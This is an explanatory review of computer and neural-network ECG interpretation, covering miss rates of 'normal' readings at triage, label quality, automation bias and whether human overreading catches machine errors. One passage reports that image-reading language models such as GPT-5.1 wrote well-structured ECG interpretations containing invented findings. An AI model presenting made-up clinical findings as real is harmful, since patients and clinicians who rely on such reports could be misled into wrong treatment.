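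These cases show that the program can call an ECG normal despite a blockage, but not how often this happens, because the researchers included a case only if Smith had recognised the blockage on a tracing the program called normal. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the neural network they tested. Smith has also disclosed, in *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as "Normal"* on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, that he has worked with a maker of ECG software.

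McLaren, Smith and colleagues have since measured a rate by reviewing every patient whom two urban emergency departments sent for emergency catheterisation as a STEMI between 2016 and 2022. Strunk (2024) summarises the results in *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with “Normal” Computer ECG Interpretations*. Of 394 patients with an artery that needed treatment, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the program called normal. The emergency physician recognised the problem in real time in six of the 16, and according to Kusterbeck, those six had their arteries reopened faster. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers left out patients whose blocked arteries nobody suspected at the time.

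The same critics wrote an editorial against Winters's study in 2022. Holmes, Winters and Bing replied in *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”* (2022). They described the editorial's example as only "reportedly" normal by computer and pointed to their own data on patients who had gone on to catheterisation.

### What should count as a miss

The two sides also disagree about the reference standard. Most of the reassuring studies used a cardiologist's later reading, which is the usual standard and easy to collect. McLaren argues that the patient's outcome should decide, and cites one of the Quebec patients, a 68-year-old woman with chest pain. The program called her ECG normal, but the emergency physician noted ST elevation in several leads and sent her for emergency catheterisation when her troponin came back positive. Her final diagnosis was a STEMI. Langlois-Carbonneau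 and colleagues called that diagnosis contentious, because her first ECG did not meet the criteria and the reviewing cardiologist had also read it as normal.

If the cardiologist's reading is the reference, a program that calls an ECG normal is counted as correct whenever the cardiologist agrees. This is a poor standard here, because the cardiologist may miss the same faint signs as the program. In studies where the cardiologist could see the machine statement, anchoring on it may also have increased agreement. Programs can also be tested against outcomes. *Electrocardiographic diagnosis of ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* (Garvey, Zegre-Hemsey and colleagues, 2016) checked three programs against whether catheterisation had found an artery responsible for the heart attack.

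Outcomes are also an imperfect measure, because some heart attacks do not show on the first ECG, as in the study that GE HealthCare cites. Mattu (2008) reports in *Normal ECGs and AMI* that 5.7% of these patients still die in hospital. An immediate reading would not have helped if the tracing showed nothing that anyone could have seen. The useful figure is the number of blocked arteries that the program calls normal but a physician on duty would recognise. The closest available is six of 16, from McLaren and Smith's review.

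### How many normal readings would exclude a rare miss

Even a study without a single miss leaves room for misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent readings is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

If a study finds no misses among 200 ECGs the machine called normal, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1.5%. An emergency department with that result could still be sending as many as 15 patients with a blocked artery to the waiting room for every 1,000 ECGs called normal. Lowering the limit to 1 per 1,000 requires about 3,000 normal readings without a miss, and lowering it to 1 per 10,000 requires about 30,000.

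Dr. Smith's ECG Blog raised this objection to Hughes's study by asking whether readers would like to be 97% sure of not missing an emergency. Deutsch's sample was ten times larger, and its absence of STEMIs supports a limit of 1.3 per 1,000. (The article prints a lower limit of 99.6% for its negative predictive value, which is more cautious than the data require. Even with the stricter 97.5% limit that the researchers used, the figure is about 99.8%.)

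A high negative predictive value is also easy to achieve when few patients have the condition. REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs* counts five STEMIs in Hughes's sample, about 0.6% of the tracings. A program that printed "normal" at random would therefore be right about the absence of a STEMI 99.4% of the time. The share of STEMIs that the program labels normal is a fairer test of safety. It labelled none of the five as normal, but by the formula above, zero out of five is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on this measure, but they could not calculate it because they did not collect the abnormal tracings.

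The two sides' results are more compatible than their conclusions. If the program calls 4.1% of STEMIs normal, as in McLaren and Smith's review, five STEMIs would produce about 0.2 false "normal" statements, or roughly 0.9 per 1,000 across Hughes's 222 normal tracings. At that rate, Deutsch and colleagues would have expected about two in their sample and had about a one in eight chance of finding none. The estimate combines data from different hospitals. It also covers only recognised STEMIs, so the rate for all blocked arteries is probably higher.

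### What the interruption costs

Skipping immediate review of ECGs the program classifies as normal would save fewer interruptions than the proposal suggests. Hughes's 222 normal ECGs in 16 weeks work out to about two a day for the whole department, and the Quebec hospital's 1,220 in a year work out to just over three a day. A large department would save more. Deutsch's hospital sees about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year, and the program classifies about 40% of its triage ECGs as normal or otherwise normal, or about nine a day from those patients alone.

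Soares and colleagues tested how interruptions affect ECG reading. Thirty-five emergency physicians watched videos of patient cases, presented as a student would present them. Every minute, the researchers paused the video and gave them an ECG, an X-ray or a laboratory result to judge in 15 seconds. The physicians identified STEMIs with 89% accuracy when interrupted and 91% without interruptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they felt unsure of a reading, however, they did worse if interrupted. The comparison provides little evidence about harm to the patient whose care is interrupted, which is the main harm the proposals aim to reduce.

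Stanley and colleagues reported that the average time from ECG to arrival in the same-day care unit fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4 after their hospital stopped reviewing ECGs the machine called normal at triage. But they compared only one five-day period before the change with another after it, and a new records system had made the recorded times less reliable. A saving of more than six hours is also far too large to come from skipping a reading that takes about a minute.

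The rates above give a rough estimate of the benefit of immediate review. If 0.9 in 1,000 tracings called normal are missed STEMIs, and physicians recognise six in 16 of these, they must read about 2,900 normal tracings to catch one. This takes about 12 hours at the 15 seconds per tracing that Soares's physicians had, or about 78 hours at the 97 seconds that Grauer and colleagues cited for a full unaided reading. Either amount of time seems reasonable for treating a major heart attack hours earlier, although the estimate leaves out any errors that the interruptions cause elsewhere. If physicians recognised all 16, they would need to read only about 1,100 tracings to catch one, so better training would increase the benefit of each interruption.

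### How well programs detect a heart attack

Conventional programs miss many heart attacks, but they do not label most of the missed tracings "normal". An older Ohio study, described in NEJM Clinician, tested a program on 200 ambulance ECGs, half of them from patients with a STEMI. The program flagged 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms among the other 100 patients. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common statements on the missed tracings were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". Under any of the triage proposals, a physician would still read such a tracing immediately.

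Newer figures are similar. Karim and colleagues put the sensitivity of conventional programs at 62–69% for infarctions in which catheterisation found the artery responsible. McLaren cites a 2021 study of emergency STEMI cases in which programs did not label 44.6% of the first ECGs as STEMI.

The perfect specificity in Ohio does not hold for harder cases. Iftikhar and colleagues studied 1,464 patients in Northern Ireland whom paramedics had referred for emergency treatment of a blocked artery but whose referrals the hospital had declined. According to the researchers, none had a STEMI, but the program had flagged a possible acute infarction in 722 (49.3%). The specialist nurses who took the referrals did so in 43.3%, and nurse and program agreed on 54.1% of patients, barely more than expected by chance.

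The case for trusting a computer's "normal" reading looks stronger outside the emergency department. In a 2002 review for the Alberta health authorities, Corabian concluded that the best programs may be as accurate as human readers in identifying normal ECGs. The review covered routine examinations of adults without symptoms and excluded emergency departments. Even for healthy adults, Corabian found no conclusive evidence that a program could replace a skilled reader.

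This conclusion cannot settle whether a "normal" ECG needs immediate review in an emergency, because the patients and the question are different. Hardly anyone at a routine examination has a coronary artery closing at that moment, so a program could miss many of the faint signs of a blockage without the errors appearing in a comparison with human readers. Patients who come to hospital with chest pain may have an artery closing, and their ECGs can change within minutes. A false "normal" at a check-up usually leaves time for another test, but in the waiting room heart muscle may be dying before anyone looks at the tracing again.

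## Neural-network ECG readers and the case for review

The programs that print "normal ECG" on triage tracings mostly apply rules that cardiologists wrote. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026), rule-based programs are still the clinical standard for automated interpretation. A neural network learns its criteria from examples. Some networks now make fewer errors than cardiologists on the same tracings, so the benefit of physician review is less clear.

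### Learning from labelled tracings

*Efficient Neural Architectures for Real-Time ECG Interpretation on Limited Hardware* (Mbilinyi, Moller-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as a grid of numbers with 12 rows, one for each lead, and 5,000 columns, one for each reading in ten seconds. The network slides small filters along the rows. In one design the paper tests, the first filters cover five neighbouring readings, about a hundredth of a second. Each filter multiplies the readings by its own set of numbers and adds up the results, so it responds strongly to one shape, such as a steep rise. Later layers combine these responses over longer stretches, another layer combines the twelve leads, and the last layers produce a score for each diagnosis.

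The numbers in the filters are arbitrary at first. During training, the computer compares the network's scores for a tracing with the label on that tracing, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this for thousands of tracings. No one programs in a definition of a P wave. A cardiologist can dispute a rule about the height of an R wave, but not the 2.59 million numbers in the smallest network that Mbilinyi and colleagues built. Training also treats every label as correct, so the network learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones.

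### Labels from signed reports

Developers need far more labelled tracings than a panel of experts could read from scratch, so they often use reports that hospitals already have. For *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (2019), researchers extracted diagnoses from cardiologists' written reports and compared them with two automatic readings from the Glasgow program. They accepted an abnormality if the cardiologist and at least one automatic reading agreed on it, and rejected it if only one automatic reading reported it. Medical students supervised by a cardiologist reviewed the remaining disagreements. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* (2022) also combined the Glasgow program's diagnoses with text from cardiologists' reports.

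This procedure can catch an error that only the cardiologist or only the program makes. But if the cardiologist saw a machine statement and accepted its mistake, the two agree and the label goes into the training data without further review. A network trained on the final reports in Smith and colleagues' study of atrial fibrillation would receive a wrong label for one tracing in ten, and about three-quarters of those labels would repeat the older program's mistake.

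Signed reports are still better labels than unedited machine statements. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues counted four pacemaker terms before and after the overread. The program's reports contained 1,133 entries with these terms, and physicians deleted 58% of them. The signed reports contained 2,669. Some of these edits may only reflect wording preferences, but a network trained on the program's text would have had less than half as many examples of pacing as one trained on the signed reports.

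Labels taken from an archive also reflect the habits of the physicians who read the most ECGs. At Cedars-Sinai, researchers limited the eight busiest readers to 10,000 tracings each, and these eight still supplied half of the sample. They deleted 76.0% of the program's pacemaker terms, while the other physicians deleted 51.3%. A network trained on the whole archive would therefore learn mostly these eight physicians' reporting habits.

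Researchers have measured the damage from wrong labels only indirectly. *Identifying the Mislabeled Training Samples of ECG Signals using Machine Learning* (2017) reports an experiment that added wrong labels to ECG training data at random and used five older types of classifier to find them. When no more than 20% of the labels were wrong, removing the suspect ones restored accuracy to the level reached with clean data. The researchers acknowledged that real labelling errors are not random, because they come from arrhythmias that look alike. A network can average out random errors but will learn consistent ones. If physicians regularly leave "atrial fibrillation" on tracings with premature beats and small P waves, the network will learn to call such tracings atrial fibrillation.

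*ECG-FM* (2025) describes a network tested on labels from one hospital and on machine-read labels from the MIMIC-IV archive. The network often scored lower on the machine-read labels. Correcting for how common each finding was removed part of the gap, and the rest was concentrated in findings that probably benefit from a cardiologist's judgement. *ECG-FM* names label quality as a plausible cause. The network reproduced many of the machine-read labels well, which shows agreement with an older program but not necessarily accuracy.

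Neither study tested whether a network learns real overread errors from its training labels, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same tracings, one with signed reports as labels and the other with labels from experts who had not seen the machine statement. If the first copy made more of the older program's mistakes, the difference would measure how many it had learned from the signed reports.

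Developers can reduce the problem by adding another reading, as in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled 8-Channel ECG Diagnosing of Abnormalities with Wide QRS Complexes* (2026), where senior cardiologists rechecked a first cardiologist's labels. For some diagnoses they can also use evidence from outside the ECG, but few do. Of the 177 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia* (2025), 171 used cardiologists' annotations as the reference standard and four used coronary angiography.

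### Two weeks of heartbeats

A patient with palpitations or fainting may wear an ECG recorder at home for days or weeks. Technicians at a testing facility review the recording with software and select episodes for a physician to see. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the DeepRhythmAI network could replace the technicians.

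The researchers used recordings averaging 14 days from 14,606 American patients, which 167 certified technicians had already analysed in ordinary clinical work. A neural network then analysed the same recordings. The researchers selected 5,235 strips of 34 seconds, mostly ones on which the network, the technicians or both had reported an arrhythmia. Seventeen panels of three physicians labelled every beat in the strips without knowing why each strip had been selected.

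The main comparison covered five critical arrhythmias. The network failed to find one at any point in the recording in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians failed in 44.3. The technicians' risk of missing a diagnosis was therefore 14.1 times as high. (The paper's discussion gives a figure of 17, which comes from a secondary analysis that ignored confusion between one critical arrhythmia and another.)

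| Arrhythmia | Cases found: network | Cases found: technicians | Reports that were right: network | Reports that were right: technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Other fast rhythms from above the ventricles, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Fast rhythm from the ventricles, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
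| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The network raised more false alarms than the technicians, about 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5. If 1,000 patients each wore a recorder for two weeks, the network would raise roughly 100 more false alarms and miss about 40 fewer diagnoses. This trade-off looks worthwhile, because a physician can reject a false alarm in a minute or so, but a missed complete heart block can be fatal. The trade-off looks worst for fast rhythms from the ventricles, where nearly three out of four of the network's reports were wrong. A physician who sees that many false alarms may start to dismiss correct reports.

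The study did not count an arrhythmia as a miss if both the network and the technicians missed it, so the true sensitivity of both is probably lower than reported. The panels could not see the network's diagnoses, but they did see its marks on the QRS complexes, which could have influenced them slightly. Medicalgorithmics, the company that makes the network, also made the recorder, and its staff took part in the study, though the steering group met without them. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference, but the results apply to one network, one type of recorder and technicians using one particular program.

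Under the arrangement Johnson and colleagues propose, a physician still confirms the episodes the network selects. The physician can remove false alarms but cannot find arrhythmias the network missed, because nobody looks at the rest of the recording.

### Networks compared with programs and cardiologists

A network can look better than a conventional twelve-lead program simply because its developers chose a different balance between misses and false alarms. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (2025), the conventional program labelled 67% of the test tracings abnormal and had an accuracy of 57%, while the network labelled 33% abnormal and had an accuracy of 83%. However, the program found 95% of the abnormal tracings and the network only 79%. When the researchers lowered the network's threshold until it also found 95%, its accuracy fell to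 52%, below the program's 57%.

The published percentages imply about 310 tracings, 83 of them abnormal. The program missed about 4 of the 83 and raised about 129 false alarms, while the network at its usual setting missed about 17 and raised about 36. Which is better depends on whether someone will review the abnormal results. If a cardiologist checks them all, the program's false alarms take time but do little harm, and its low miss rate is valuable. Without that check, the children's families receive the false alarms.

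*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for STEMI. AI-assisted interpretation found 96.7% of the STEMIs, compared with 68.3% for physicians, but correctly cleared only 75.9% of the other tracings, compared with 84.5% for physicians. The published predictive values imply that about half of the tracings showed a STEMI, a far higher share than at ordinary triage. If 10 of 1,000 triage tracings showed a STEMI and the same rates applied, AI assistance would find about three more STEMIs and raise about 85 more false alarms. There would probably be fewer extra false alarms in practice, because most triage tracings are easier to clear.

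Some networks learn from whether the artery was blocked. PMcardio, a smartphone app that reads photographs of printed ECGs, learned from more than 200,000 tracings linked to clinical outcomes and angiography, so it cannot learn an overreader's mistake about whether an artery was blocked. Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, tested it on 33 tracings from patients in the Lausanne area. The emergency physicians had been unsure about all of them and had asked an interventional cardiologist for advice.

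Angiography showed a blocked or nearly blocked artery in 13 of the 33 patients. The app detected all 13, and three interventional cardiologists, reading independently, detected 8, 11 and 8. The app also raised false alarms for 8 of the other 20 patients, and the cardiologists for 6, 10 and 9. If one of these cardiologists had been able to veto the app and had judged as they did here, they would have cancelled between two and five correct alarms. In practice, a cardiologist would also know the patient's symptoms, which these three did not, and might reconsider after seeing the app's result.

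The sample is too small to show that the app never misses a blockage, since 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 75%. It also excludes critically ill patients, because the study required written consent. In the larger *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025), the app was right 76 times out of 76 on each of eight diagnoses, while health professionals scored from 38.2% to 92.1%. The identical perfect scores suggest that the app read the same few tracings repeatedly, which makes them less informative than they appear.

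### Readers with the network's answer

To find out whether a physician improves on a network, researchers need to score the network alone, the physician alone and the physician with the network on the same ECGs. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for cardiomyopathy, a group of heart muscle diseases, in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*. They trained the network partly on heart scans so it would learn to infer the size and thickness of the heart's chambers from the ECG.

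Six cardiologists with 3 to 11 years of experience read 403 ECGs, 260 of them from patients with cardiomyopathy. They first read the ECGs without the network's output. A month later they read them again in a new random order, with the network's probability and diagnosis. They received no feedback between rounds.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers on 403 tracings |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64.6% | 143 |
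| Cardiologists with the network | about 74% | 106 |
| Network alone | 82.9% | 69 |

The middle row follows from the published sensitivity, which rose from 56.9% to 67.8% with the network's help, and specificity, which rose from 78.7% to 84.3%. The cardiologists clearly did better with the network than without it, but about nine percentage points worse than the network alone. The network made 69 errors and the average assisted reader made 106, so that reader must have misclassified at least 37 tracings that the network had classified correctly.

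Across the six readers, 317 wrong answers became right in the second round and 100 right answers became wrong. Not all of these changes resulted from the network's advice, because expert readers often contradict their own earlier readings. These cardiologists changed 17% of their answers. But such inconsistency would not produce a net gain of 217 correct answers. Practice might explain a little of the gain, as in Kashou's experiment, because every reader first saw the tracings without help. The month between rounds and the lack of feedback make a large practice effect unlikely.

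The design may also overstate the network's lead. The controls in this set were relatively healthy, which makes cardiomyopathy easier to distinguish. On a separate test set from the same hospital, the network was right only 69.7% of the time. The cardiologists had no clinical information and do not normally diagnose cardiomyopathy from an ECG. They would probably do better against a network on rhythm, which they read from ECGs every day.

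An earlier comparison on arrhythmias also found that the network could correct more cardiologist errors than cardiologists could correct network errors. In *Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis* (2024), a network and three cardiologists read the same 1,261 tracings. Only the network was right on 105, and at least one cardiologist was right on 22 or more that the network misread. Reviewers cannot tell these two groups of tracings apart in advance, and if they overrule the network whenever they disagree, they will lose more correct readings than they gain.

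### Which products keep a check

Researchers have described products whose workflows omit different steps of human review. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a British screening trial for atrial fibrillation in which the company iRhythm analysed recordings with an FDA-cleared neural network. iRhythm's technicians reviewed the network's findings and sent a report to the researchers in Oxford, who did no overread. The trial required no further test to confirm atrial fibrillation, although family doctors could order one. Johnson and colleagues instead propose removing the technician's review and keeping the physician's.

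*A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps the traditional step of clinician review. Clinicians see the network's interpretations with confidence scores and can confirm, modify or override them before finalising the report. The developers also use corrected labels in later training, so clinicians' corrections should improve the next version of the network. But if clinicians confirm an error, the network may learn it as a verified diagnosis. A careless check could therefore do more damage here than with a rule-based program, which does not change when someone signs its report.

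PMcardio returns its result directly to the person who photographs the tracing, with no technician or overreader in between. That person is supposed to be a clinician, who acts as first reader and decides whether to trust the app. General-purpose chatbots do not require a clinician. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and medical models such as MedGemma, and found that they often wrote well-structured interpretations containing invented findings. They advised the public not to trust these interpretations without independent verification. Newer models may do better, but a patient without medical training cannot check a report against the tracing.

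### Whether better networks need more review or less

The argument for less review is that someone checking an accurate network, like Tsai's residents, may spoil more right statements than they correct wrong ones. Let e be the share of the network's statements that are wrong, c the share of wrong statements that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right statements that the reviewer spoils. Review improves the reports only if

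e × c > (1 − e) × s, which means e > s / (c + s).

In Smith and colleagues' study, overreaders corrected about 62% of the computer's wrong statements on atrial fibrillation and made about 3% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, review removes more errors than it adds only if more than about 4.6% of the computer's statements are wrong.

| Network's errors per 1,000 statements | Corrected by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Errors in the final reports |
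|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 124 | 24 | 100 |
| 100 | 62 | 27 | 65 |
| 50 | 31 | 29 | 48 |
| 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 |

The same overread that halves the errors of a poor program would nearly double those of a very good one. Like the estimates for Tsai's residents, this calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that reviewers behave the same way however accurate the program is. Reviewers who have learned to trust a network will probably make fewer unnecessary changes, but they will also correct fewer of its mistakes, so their review will have little effect either way.

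The argument for more review, or at least for a different kind, is that rare errors are harder to find. DeepRhythmAI missed a critical arrhythmia in about one patient in 310. To find one such miss, a technician would have to review about 310 recordings containing more than twelve years of heartbeats. Johnson and colleagues' data suggest that this would work poorly, since the technicians' risk of missing a diagnosis was 7.8 times the network's on recordings of one or two days and 17.9 times on recordings of eight days or more. They suggested fatigue, time pressure and information overload as possible causes. The two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap, but the increase is what one would expect if human attention fails over long recordings.

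A reviewer might do better if the network showed which part of the tracing led to its diagnosis, and developers often provide a heat map to show this. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, compared 13 methods of producing these maps with the parts of the ECG that clinical guidelines tell physicians to examine. Nine of the 13 did worse than random highlighting on at least one of four conditions. For ischaemia, one common method placed only 4.6% of its emphasis on the ST segment, where physicians look, while random highlighting placed 38.1% there. Many of the methods simply emphasised the tallest waves.

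A modified version of the same method raised the share on the ST segment to 63.8%, so developers can improve the maps. But Gumpfer and colleagues measured how well the maps agreed with the guidelines, not whether they showed what the network used. A map that always highlights the ST segment would score well for ischaemia even if the network had relied on something else. An overreader could then see a plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis and have one more reason to accept it.

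Dropping human readers would also make the network's misses harder to count. Johnson and colleagues could estimate them only because technicians had independently read the same recordings. Without technicians, a testing facility could fail to notice if the network began to miss more arrhythmias on a new recorder or in a different group of patients. It could keep some ability to detect such a change by having people read a small random sample of recordings without seeing the network's results.

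## What separates effective review from nominal review

A hospital could also use a blind sample of this kind to check whether its overread works. In effective review, the reader corrects most of the program's errors and adds few new ones. Review is nominal when the hospital requires and records it but the reader corrects few errors. The reader signs the report in both cases, so a hospital can't tell them apart from signed reports alone.

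### Why a count of changes is not enough

Many hospitals keep both the machine statement and the signed report, so they can easily count how many statements their physicians change. The count depends on the program as well as the reader. If e is the share of statements that are wrong, c the correction rate and s the share of right statements that the reader spoils, then

share changed = e × c + (1 − e) × s.

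The formula leaves out cases where a reader replaces one error with another. Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate the problem. Each has 1,000 machine statements and readers who never change a correct statement to an incorrect one.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine statements | 50 | 180 |
| Statements the reader corrects | 45 | 45 |
| Share of statements changed | 4.5% | 4.5% |
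| Correction rate | 90% | 25% |
| Errors in the signed reports | 5 | 135 |

Both hospitals would report that physicians changed 4.5% of statements, but patients at Hospital B would have 27 times as many wrong reports in their files. A low percentage of changed statements is reassuring only if the program is accurate, and the percentage doesn't measure accuracy.

The falling share of changed reports at Cedars-Sinai is ambiguous for the same reason. Researchers could find out how much of the fall came from better software by running the newest version on the 2011 tracings.

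To measure the correction rate itself, a hospital first has to find the errors, including those that the overreader signed. Experts have to reread a sample of tracings without seeing the machine statement. If the true rate is near 72%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.10² ≈ 77 wrong statements.

The more accurate a program is, the more of its statements the experts would have to reread to find out whether anyone is checking them. If 19% of atrial fibrillation statements are wrong, they would have to reread about 410 to find 77 errors. If 2% of a program's statements are wrong, they would have to reread nearly 3,900.

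### How many errors survive one reader, and two

Bogun and colleagues found that 19% of the program's atrial fibrillation statements were wrong, and that overreading cardiologists corrected 72% of these errors. At those rates, 190 of every 1,000 statements are wrong, and the overreader corrects about 137 of them and misses about 53. If the overreader leaves every correct statement alone, 863 reports still say "atrial fibrillation" and about 6% of them are wrong, compared with 19% before review.

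Hospitals often have two readers, and how many errors they catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones. First readers who were not cardiologists missed 29% of errors, and overreaders missed 28%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.29 × 0.28, or about 8%, of the errors.

| How the two readers' misses are related | Errors that survive both | Wrong statements left per 1,000 |
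|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 8% | 15 |
| 15% of errors defeat both readers, and their other misses are unrelated | 17% | 33 |
| The overreader misses only errors that the first reader also missed | 28% | 53 |

In the bottom row, the overread adds almost nothing, because the first reader alone would have left 55 errors. Each reader's correction rate is the same in all three rows, so a hospital cannot use those rates to tell which row describes it. It would have to take a set of known errors and count how many both readers missed.

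Because both readers work from the same printout and tracing, the true figure is probably well above 8%. Some evidence from aviation supports this. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as subject to automation bias as people deciding alone. The two ECG readers may be somewhat more independent than crew members, though, because they work hours apart instead of deciding together.

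The table also counts only the errors that remain in the final report. At the time of treatment, the first reader has missed 55 of the 190 errors, whether or not the overreader corrects them later. A hospital therefore needs separate correction rates for the time of treatment and the final report, because the second can be high while the first is low.

### Attention and expertise

Inattention may explain why cardiologists sign incorrect computer readings of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm they know how to recognise. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and concluded that attention plays the central role in the errors they make. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works, appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well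 as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an overreader signs "atrial fibrillation" on a tracing with visible P waves. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an overreader signs "sinus rhythm" on a tracing of atrial flutter. The review found that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

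This account fits the difference Anh and colleagues found between cardiologists treating their own patients and cardiologists working through a queue, though the two groups also differed in how much they knew about the patients.

A mammography experiment gives some idea of how much expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

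| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the drop must come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, as in the Czech experiment with ECGs. But the last column is close to a correction rate, and even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The readers had a run of good advice first, which resembles hospital work more closely than a test in which every other statement is wrong. ECG overreaders may well do better, though, because neighbouring categories on a graded scale are easier to confuse than sinus rhythm and atrial fibrillation.

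### What the reader needs

Readers notice a wrong computer statement more easily if they have already formed their own opinion. Based on Tsai's figures, residents who read the ECG without the computer's printout would have disagreed with about 65 of 100 wrong statements, compared with about 32 for residents who saw the printout.

Blind reading also produced more false alarms. The residents disagreed with the computer's correct statements 47% of the time when reading blind and 32% of the time with the printout. If 100 of 1,000 statements were wrong, blind readers would raise 65 justified objections and 422 unjustified ones, while readers with the printout would raise 32 and 287. Someone has to settle each objection. Cardiologists read more accurately than residents and would raise far fewer unjustified objections, but no one has tested blind reading on the people who do most overreads.

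The overreader also needs clinical context, such as why the ECG was ordered, whether the patient has a pacemaker, and what earlier tracings showed. Earlier tracings are safer evidence than a list of past diagnoses, because a listed diagnosis such as "atrial fibrillation" may come from an earlier computer interpretation.

The evidence that time pressure impairs review is weaker than one might expect. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about competing tasks suggests that a long queue and frequent interruptions should lower the correction rate. But in a study by Soares and colleagues, emergency physicians recognised heart attacks about as well when interrupted every minute as when undisturbed. They made a single judgement without seeing a computer interpretation, so the result may not apply to overreading. Researchers could use an archive that records when physicians sign each report to check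 whether corrections become rarer towards the end of a batch.

Overreaders have full authority to change a statement, but changing it takes more effort than accepting it because the reader has to delete the program's text and write something else. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), an essay on AI for examining bone marrow, recommends designing software so that disagreement is easy and requiring a documented confirmation before a result enters the record, but it offers no data. A required confirmation could become a reflex, and the ECG signature is already a confirmation of this kind.

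The overreader's authority also has to extend beyond correcting the report. An overreader who finds a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation two days late has to reach whoever prescribed the blood thinner, or the patient will keep taking the drug despite the corrected report.

Most overreaders get little feedback, because no system notifies them when they have signed a false diagnosis. Years of reading this way may make them more confident but no more accurate.

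Feedback also makes overreaders more accountable. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Signing a report makes the overreader formally responsible for it, but if nobody rereads signed reports, the overreader has little reason to expect questions about any one of them. In another simulator study, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were not. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is compatible with this result if instructions reduce it temporarily without eliminating it. A warning given just before a test may also lose its effect after a thousand routine tracings.

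### Laws that rely on a human check

Like cardiology societies, governments have assumed that a person in the process will catch the machine's errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms in the public sector. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and 7 call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

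Read literally, the first group of documents lets an agency avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything, and Green argues that this gives agencies an incentive to do so. The seven stricter documents rule out a rubber stamp but give no standard for recognising one. They do suggest that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output.

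ECG overreading has long met the first requirement. It comes closer to meeting the second than most uses of algorithms do, because the rules in conventional programs are largely cardiologists' own criteria. Even so, overreaders still sign incorrect diagnostic statements. An overreader with a queue of ECGs and no patient chart is least able to meet the third requirement.

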